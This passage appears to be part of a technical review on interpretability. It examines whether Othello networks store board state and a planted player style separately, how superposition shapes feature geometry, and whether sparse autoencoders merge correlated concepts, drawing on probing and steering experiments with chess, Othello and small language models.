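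Hiding one agent's actions can break the factoring. In further experiments, an ideal predictor needed 8 dimensions when it saw both agents' actions and about 22 when it saw only one agent's. The average for the trained networks also rose, from 16 dimensions to 27. This might seem to rule out applying the theory to Othello, where the transcript lists the moves but never shows the board.

### Why beliefs about board and style factor

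The board in Othello is a special kind of hidden state, because the moves determine it exactly. Leaving it out of the transcript therefore hides nothing from a predictor that can apply the rules. In the styled game that opened with C5 and C4, for example, the board after two moves is certain, so a joint belief gives 92% to "top left, this board", 7% to "top right, this board", and zero to every combination with a different board. In general,

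P(style, board | moves) = P(style | moves) × [1 for the actual board, 0 for any other].

Whenever one of two facts is certain, the joint belief about them is the product of the separate beliefs. This holds however strongly style and board are correlated across games. Lists of moves that suggest a top-left player usually also lead to a crowded top left corner, but the moves still determine the board, so there is no uncertainty about the board that could depend on the style. The same argument applies to skill and position in chess, since the text of a game fixes the position.

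MetaOthello, the experiment with two rule sets, shows how a factored belief could fail. After an ambiguous list of moves, the game may be Classic with one board or NoMidFlip with another. If the two games are equally likely, a factored belief about "game" and "board" would give a quarter of the probability to Classic with the NoMidFlip board, an impossible combination. A network can avoid this problem by tracking both boards. Each board is certain given its rules, so the only uncertainty is which game is being played.

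The result for Othello is weaker than the one that Shai and colleagues proved for their processes, because the update doesn't split. To revise its belief about the style after a move m, a predictor computes

P(style | moves, m) ∝ P(style | moves) × P(m | style, board),

and the last term depends on style and board together. When white answers C5 with C6, the odds of top right against top left rise by a factor of 13. On a board where the top row has exactly one legal move, both of these types prefer that move, so C6 would not distinguish them at all. The same symbol carries different evidence on different boards, and no fixed table for style alone can express that.

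If the transcript listed the board after every move, the updates would split as Ehrlich and colleagues describe, with the board as an input to the player update. A transformer could approximate this by working out the board in early layers and treating it as known in later ones. It could also use a shortcut, since moves near the top are evidence for a top type on most boards. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), attention combined the vectors for individual symbols into a single coordinate that tracked the evidence about a hidden cause. An Othello network could similarly add up rough evidence from the moves without computing the board, though it would lose some accuracy.

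Another difference is that an Othello network has to combine style and board before its output layer, for example into a feature for "a top-left player would choose C4 here". In the experiments by Shai and colleagues, the belief about each process corresponds one to one with a forecast of that process's own output, so a network can keep the parts separate right up to its prediction. In Othello, whether C4 should get a high probability depends on whether C4 is the favourite of the likely player type on this board, and a linear output layer can't compute that from the sum of a style vector and a board vector.

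The theory therefore suggests separate encodings in the middle of the network and joint ones near the output. A style probe on a late layer might read the joint features. If so, adding the probe's direction to the activations would raise or lower the probabilities of particular moves without changing the network's estimate of the player. Finding style and board state entangled in the last layers would be weak evidence of how the network stores them earlier.

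### When sharing directions is useful

A network can hold a belief in factored form and still store its parts in overlapping directions. In the pretrained language models that Zhang and Marin-Llobet studied, the two timers combined roughly by addition although their planes were far from perpendicular. Research on superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions, addresses whether overlap is harmful, harmless or useful.

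Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied autoencoders that compress many features into a short vector and then reconstruct them. Feature i has a value fᵢ and a direction wᵢ, and the reconstruction is

f̂ᵢ = σ(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ), where j runs over the other features.

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference from every other feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ. The constant bᵢ is a learned offset. The function σ either leaves the result unchanged or, in a ReLU network, sets negative values to zero.

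The usual view treats interference as noise. If features are rare and unrelated, a network can place their directions so that the interference is small or negative, and the ReLU removes it. Prieto and colleagues point out that with correlated features the interference can instead contain useful information. Suppose two features always have the same value, and the network stores both along a single dimension with w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2. The reconstruction of the first is then

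f̂₁ = ½f₁ + ½f₂ = f₁.

When a network stores two perfectly correlated features in one shared dimension, half of its reconstruction of each feature comes from the other. The sum of squared weights is 1, compared with 2 if each feature had its own dimension, so weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours sharing. If the correlation is 0.8 instead, sharing loses only 10% of each feature's variance, all of it in cases where the features differ. For example, when the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the network reconstructs both as ½. It also can't change one reconstruction without changing the other, since it stores a single number for both.

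The main artificial example has twelve features with a cyclic correlation, like the months of the year. January tends to occur with December and February and rarely occurs with July. Prieto and colleagues varied only the number of dimensions available to a ReLU autoencoder.

| Dimensions | Arrangement of the twelve features |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | A circular pattern, in which neighbouring months have similar directions |
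| 6 to 10 | Pairs that point in opposite directions along a shared axis |
| 12 | A separate, orthogonal direction for each feature |

In the circular pattern, interference from neighbouring months helps the reconstruction. In the opposite pairs, an active feature pushes its partner below zero, and the ReLU removes this interference. With twelve dimensions, overlap has no further benefit. The correlation was the same throughout, so it doesn't determine the geometry alone, and the number of available dimensions matters at least as much.

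Text gave similar results. When an autoencoder compressed the presence or absence of 10,000 common words in passages from Wikipedia, words on related subjects formed clusters. The clusters weakened as the compressed vector grew from 200 to 800 dimensions and reappeared with weight decay. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but in 81% of the passages that contained it, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. Reconstructing a concept stored this way therefore depends on the concepts that usually appear with it. Similarly, a style estimate that relied on a crowded corner would be least accurate in games where the usual correlation between style and crowding did not hold.

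Overlap can also have causes other than correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to state the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities occurred only once, so no cities were correlated, but the city vectors still formed a map because the task requires coordinates. Similarly, an Othello network needs each square's location to apply a preference for a corner. If its style directions resembled those of the squares near that corner, the cause might be this use of location rather than a correlation in the training games.

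### Which conditions the Othello networks meet

The two lines of theory are compatible because they describe different conditions. Shai and colleagues trained without weight decay and gave their transformers at least 48 dimensions for beliefs that needed ten. Prieto and colleagues found the most sharing with tight compression or weight decay. A network trained on styled Othello games meets some of the conditions from each.

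| Condition | What it favours | Othello with a planted style |
|---|---|---|
| The joint belief is a product | Separate encodings | Met, since the moves fix the board |
| The prediction depends on one concept at a time | Separate encodings up to the output | Not met |
| More features than dimensions | Shared directions | Not met by board and style alone |
| Weight decay | Shared directions | Effect not tested |
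| A few patterns explain most of the variation | Shared directions | Partly met |

The network should have enough dimensions to encode both concepts. Each of the 60 playable squares can be empty, mine or yours, which takes two numbers, and each of the four centre squares takes one because it is never empty, so the board takes 124. Probabilities for four player types take three more because they sum to 1, so a factored encoding fits in 127 of the network's 512 dimensions. A joint encoding that kept a copy of the board for each type, weighted by that type's probability, would need 4 × 125 − 1 = 499, leaving only 13 dimensions for anything else.

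The network also has to store other things, such as earlier moves, the lines along which discs flip, and the features that combine style with board. Computing takes space too. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes families of logical tasks for which a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than to store them. So the full set of features might well exceed 512.

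Even if the model makes some features share dimensions, board and style are poor candidates for the most common kind of sharing, which is between features that rarely occur together. Every position has both a board and a style. A ReLU also filters interference well only when few features are active at once, and dozens of squares are occupied in the middle of an Othello game. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of sharing from sharing between related features, which remains possible here. The direction for style would then partly overlap with the representation of a crowded corner.

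Such sharing would work better for style than for the board. The network needs the exact state of every square to find the legal moves, and a board reconstructed from a few typical patterns would contain many errors. The network can tolerate some error in the style, especially since a crowded corner usually indicates the right type. We might therefore expect its estimate of the style to depend on the board, but its representation of the board to depend little on the style. The autoencoders couldn't show this asymmetry because they use the same weights to store a feature and to read it, which makes the interference equal in both directions. A transformer can use different weights for storing and reading, so its interference can be unequal.

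Some evidence suggests that Othello networks share directions even when they have more dimensions than they need. Neighbouring squares have similar probe directions, which resembles the arrangement of neighbouring months, although part of the similarity between squares comes from the probes themselves.

Theory allows a model to store board and style separately even when they are correlated in the training games, so the correlation alone doesn't explain the disturbance that followed Baldwin's style edit. But theory doesn't guarantee separation, because factoring is only a tendency observed in small networks trained on artificial data, and Othello doesn't meet the exact condition for it.

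Researchers could test this directly by training networks of different widths (for example, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 dimensions) on the same styled games, with and without weight decay, and measuring the overlap between style and board in the middle layers. They would have to estimate the directions by regressing the activations on both concepts at once, so that the probes don't create the overlap. If networks share directions to save space, the overlap should grow in narrower networks and under weight decay, and should point towards the crowded corner. If they factor whenever the belief allows it, the overlap should stay small at every width that leaves room for both concepts.

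## Can sparse autoencoders recover correlated concepts one at a time?

Regressing the activations on style and board together keeps the two separate in the probes, but only for concepts the researcher has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. If they worked as intended, an SAE trained on Baldwin's network would produce some features for the corner preferences and others for the squares, and a researcher could change the style features without changing the board features.

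### Why merging two concepts can pay

The standard SAE turns an activation vector x into feature activations fᵢ, most of them zero, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ) and x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + b,

where every direction dᵢ has length one. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activation of the features. The formula doesn't refer to concepts, so the SAE separates them only if doing so lowers the sum of the two terms.

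Suppose that style and crowding are each present at half of all positions and absent from the rest, with a correlation of 0.8, and that the network stores them as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then both concepts are present at 45% of positions, neither at 45%, only style at 5%, and only crowding at 5%. An SAE with one feature per concept reconstructs every position exactly. When both concepts are present, each feature has an activation of 1, for a total of 2. The total activation averages 1.00 over all positions.

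A third feature along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild (1, 1) by itself with an activation of 1.41. Adding it lowers the average total activation to 0.74 and keeps the reconstruction exact. This is a 26% reduction, compared with 15% when the concepts are independent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this incentive to learn a combined feature for any two factors that often occur together.

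The resulting features are hard to use. Steering the merged feature changes style and crowding together. The feature that points only along style is active only in the 5% of positions where the corner isn't crowded, so it misses 90% of the positions that have the style.

Raising the sparsity penalty does not solve the problem of correlated concepts. According to *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), correlations in language-model activations violate a condition that sparse methods need to find the right directions. A penalty strong enough to suppress the spurious features also shrank feature activations by about 25%.

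### Too few active features

L0 is the average number of features active on an input. Researchers set it directly or through λ, and have usually treated the choice as a matter of preference. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value, and that SAEs mix correlated concepts when it is set too low.

The two-concept example shows why. If the SAE may use only one feature per position, separate features leave out one concept whenever both are present, which gives an average squared error of 0.45. A single merged feature produces error only when one concept occurs alone, and its average squared error is 0.05.

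Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from five concepts with perpendicular directions. Each concept was present 40% of the time, so inputs contained two on average. The first concept was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an average of two active features per input (an L0 of 2) recovered all five directions. With an L0 of 1.8, the features for the other four concepts each absorbed part of the first concept's direction, even though training started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, these features absorbed a negative component of that direction instead, so steering with one of them would also suppress the first concept.

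A larger version had 50 concepts with random correlations, with an average of 11 present at a time. The SAE found the correct features at an L0 of 11 and still found many of them at 18, but at 5 every feature was a mixture of concepts. Yet at an L0 of 5, this SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE given the correct directions. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would have led them to reject the correct SAE. Starting with L0 too low and raising it later in training didn't fully repair the features, but starting too high and lowering it did.

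Nobody knows the true number of active concepts in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing. A feature for one concept should overlap little with inputs that lack the concept, while a feature that mixes concepts overlaps with many inputs. In the 50-concept model, this overlap was lowest at the correct L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks in which a classifier can use only a few features at a time. Most of the published SAEs in their survey had an L0 below 100.

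The evidence from language models is indirect. The artificial concepts had perpendicular directions, so any overlap came from the SAE. But if a language model itself stores related concepts in overlapping directions, a correct SAE would show some overlap too. The agreement with the classification benchmark makes it more likely that a low L0 is harmful, though it doesn't show which concepts the features mixed.

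### Four known concepts in generated sentences

Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. An active, present-tense, positive science sentence might describe a brilliant scientist celebrating remarkable findings. They correlated sentiment with subject area by oversampling positive sentences about science, in steps from no correlation to a setting of 1.0. They then trained probes and several types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for these sentences.

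For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", they picked the feature whose activation correlated best with it. They then measured that correlation on 1,007 test sentences in which the concepts were independent. Probes identified the concepts best until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached 0.9. Scores for both the probes and SpADE, an SAE type that makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged, were steady up to a training correlation of 0.5 and fell beyond it.

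The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, kept its scores even when the correlation setting was 1.0. The theory behind SSAEs includes the extra assumptions needed to separate perfectly correlated concepts, but the concepts may also have been less correlated in the sentences than the setting suggests. The paper describes sentiment as evenly spread over the subjects other than science. With four equally common subjects, many positive sentences would then be about subjects other than science, and the ordinary correlation coefficient could not exceed about 0.58.

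Mueller and colleagues also trained classifiers on the features and measured how much each feature contributed to each prediction. Most features were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier usually needed about ten features before its score levelled off, and with the standard ReLU SAEs the score was still rising at 50 features. By these measures, the concepts could be distinguished from one another, but not by using a single feature for each.

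### Steering one feature

To find out whether the concepts could be changed separately, Mueller and colleagues set the best feature for a concept value to five times its highest activation in training. Probes on the model's last layer then measured the change in every concept. Write Δ(i → j) for the size of the change in the log-odds of value j after steering the feature for value i. The two scores are

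selectivity of feature i = Δ(i → i) / Σⱼ Δ(i → j),

independence of value i = Δ(i → i) / Σⱼ Δ(j → i),

where j runs over the values of the other three concepts. Selectivity is low if the feature for "science" also changes tense or sentiment. Independence is low if the features for tense and sentiment also change "science".

| SAE type | Correlation in SAE training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
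|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Half of these averages lie between 0.2 and 0.4. The denominator adds up the changes in seven to nine other values, so a feature that changed every value equally would have a selectivity of only 0.11 to 0.14. At a score of 0.3, the intended change is two to three times as large as a typical unintended one. The sum also counts some changes twice, since a push towards the past tense is a push away from the present. The features are therefore more selective than their scores may suggest, but the side effects are still large. A few features did much better, and the best independence score was 1.67.

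The correlation in the SAE's training data made little difference. The ReLU scores were almost the same at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9, while the Top-K scores fell on Pythia and rose on Gemma. The side effects were already present at 0.1, so correlated training data can't be their main source.

The choice of feature could be another source, because a feature that detects a concept well may steer it poorly. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen for their estimated effect on the last-layer probes. Steering with these features had larger effects but was slightly less selective.

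### Effects that add up

When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the sum of the features' separate effects predicted the joint effect with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, so interactions between features can't explain the side effects.

This additivity is compatible with the low selectivity. Effects are additive if steering one feature has the same effect whether or not another is also steered, and this can hold even when each feature affects several concepts. Suppose that steering feature A raises the log-odds of science by 3 and of positive sentiment by 1, and that steering feature B raises them by 1 and 4. If the features don't interact, steering both raises the log-odds of science by 4 and of positive sentiment by 5, although neither feature controls a single concept.

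The same thing follows from the algebra of spillover, because the changes that two steering vectors make to a linear readout always add up. The near-perfect R² for the SSAEs therefore tells us little. They act on the model's last layer, which the probes also read, so no later computation can make the effects interact. The result is more informative for the ReLU and Top-K SAEs, which act in the middle of the model.

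### The language models stayed the same

Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation only in the sentences they used to train the SAEs and probes. Pythia and Gemma had already been trained on ordinary text, and their weights stayed fixed. The experiment therefore tests the SAEs and probes, but not what a network learns when the concepts are correlated in its own training data, as style and board are in Baldwin's games.

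A probe that works at a correlation of 0.5 was applied to a network trained on plenty of text in which science and good news are unrelated. A network trained only on the correlated sentences might not store the two separately. The side effects of steering could also partly reflect associations that Pythia and Gemma learned from ordinary text, where scientific writing, for example, uses the passive voice more than stories do. The experiment didn't measure those associations.

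### SAEs on chess and Othello networks

Board games have hundreds of known concepts, which an early benchmark used to test SAEs. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs each on an Othello network and a chess network. To measure coverage, they found the feature that best detects each property of the board, such as a knight on f3, and averaged the F1 scores, which combine how often a detection is right with how many cases are detected. To measure board reconstruction, they took all the features that are right at least 95% of the time about some property and checked how much of the board those features recover together.

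Both scores can be high for an SAE that merges correlated concepts. In the two-concept example, the merged feature is active only when style and crowding are both present. It detects style with no false positives and finds 90% of cases, for an F1 score of 0.95, and its score for crowding is the same. Board reconstruction penalizes merging even less, because a feature for a common arrangement of several pieces counts as a reliable detector of each piece. The benchmark therefore measures how much of the board the SAE captures, but provides little evidence about whether its features would change one square at a time.

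A feature can also score highly on a concept while responding to something that occurs with it. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg examined 30 features that the benchmark had rated as perfect detectors of check, an attack on the king. In written chess games, a "+" follows every move that gives check. When they deleted the "+", the features almost never activated, although the king was still under attack. The network still put about 60% of its probability on legal moves, more than they would expect if it had ignored the check, so it apparently had some information about the attack that these features did not capture. Kutasov and Steinberg did the project in five days and warn of possible bugs, but deleting the "+" is a good example of how to break a correlation that always holds in the ordinary data.

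Two years after the benchmark, Davis and colleagues compared SAEs with linear probes on the chess network they had used in their piece-deletion experiments. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features at each layer. A linear probe on the SAE's features recovered the board state with at most 88% accuracy, compared with 95% for a probe on the raw activations. For editing, they built one vector from the weights of the probe on SAE features and another from the difference in average features between positions with and without a given piece.

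With the SAE-based edits, the model put about 41% of its probability on moves that were legal without the piece. This was barely more than the 41.0% with no edit and far below the 88.8% with the ordinary probe's edits.

Davis and colleagues suggest that the SAEs, which train without labels, split the activations in whatever way lowers the reconstruction error, and that the resulting parts don't match pieces and squares. The SAEs' low L0, the average number of features active per input, may have contributed to this mismatch. It was only 10 to 20, depending on the layer, but a chess position in the opening has close to 32 pieces, so an SAE with so few active features can't give each piece its own. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument applies, the SAE would merge pieces that tend to occur together.

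The second vector is also a poor test of SAEs. An SAE converts features back to activations linearly, so converting the difference in average features gives the difference in average reconstructions. Since the reconstructions closely resembled the original activations, this vector must be close to the plain difference of means, which also picks up whatever is correlated with the piece. Davis and colleagues didn't test the plain difference of means, so the failure may come from that method instead of the SAE. Also, neither vector changed just one feature. In the chess network Maia-2, by contrast, amplifying selected SAE features improved the choice of moves.

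Some SAEs have helped distinguish illegal moves from legal ones in Othello. *From States to Dynamics* measured how far Othello-GPT's activations shift from one move to the next, and compared the sizes of these steps before and after each move. This comparison ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time. Measuring the steps in SAE features instead improved the result for several of the eight SAE types tested, and the best, a gated SAE, reached about 75%. The measure uses all the features together, so a good result doesn't require any single feature to represent one concept.

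None of these networks learned from games with a planted style. Researchers could use Baldwin's style-trained network to test whether a fault in the SAE or a shared encoding in the network causes concepts to be mixed. They could train one SAE on ordinary styled games and another on games selected so that player type and crowding are uncorrelated. If only the first SAE mixed the two concepts, the correlation in its training data would be the cause. If both did, the network might store the concepts together, or L0 might be too low. Dozens of squares are occupied in the middle of a game, so the comparison would need SAEs with an L0 at least that high, and preferably a range of higher values.
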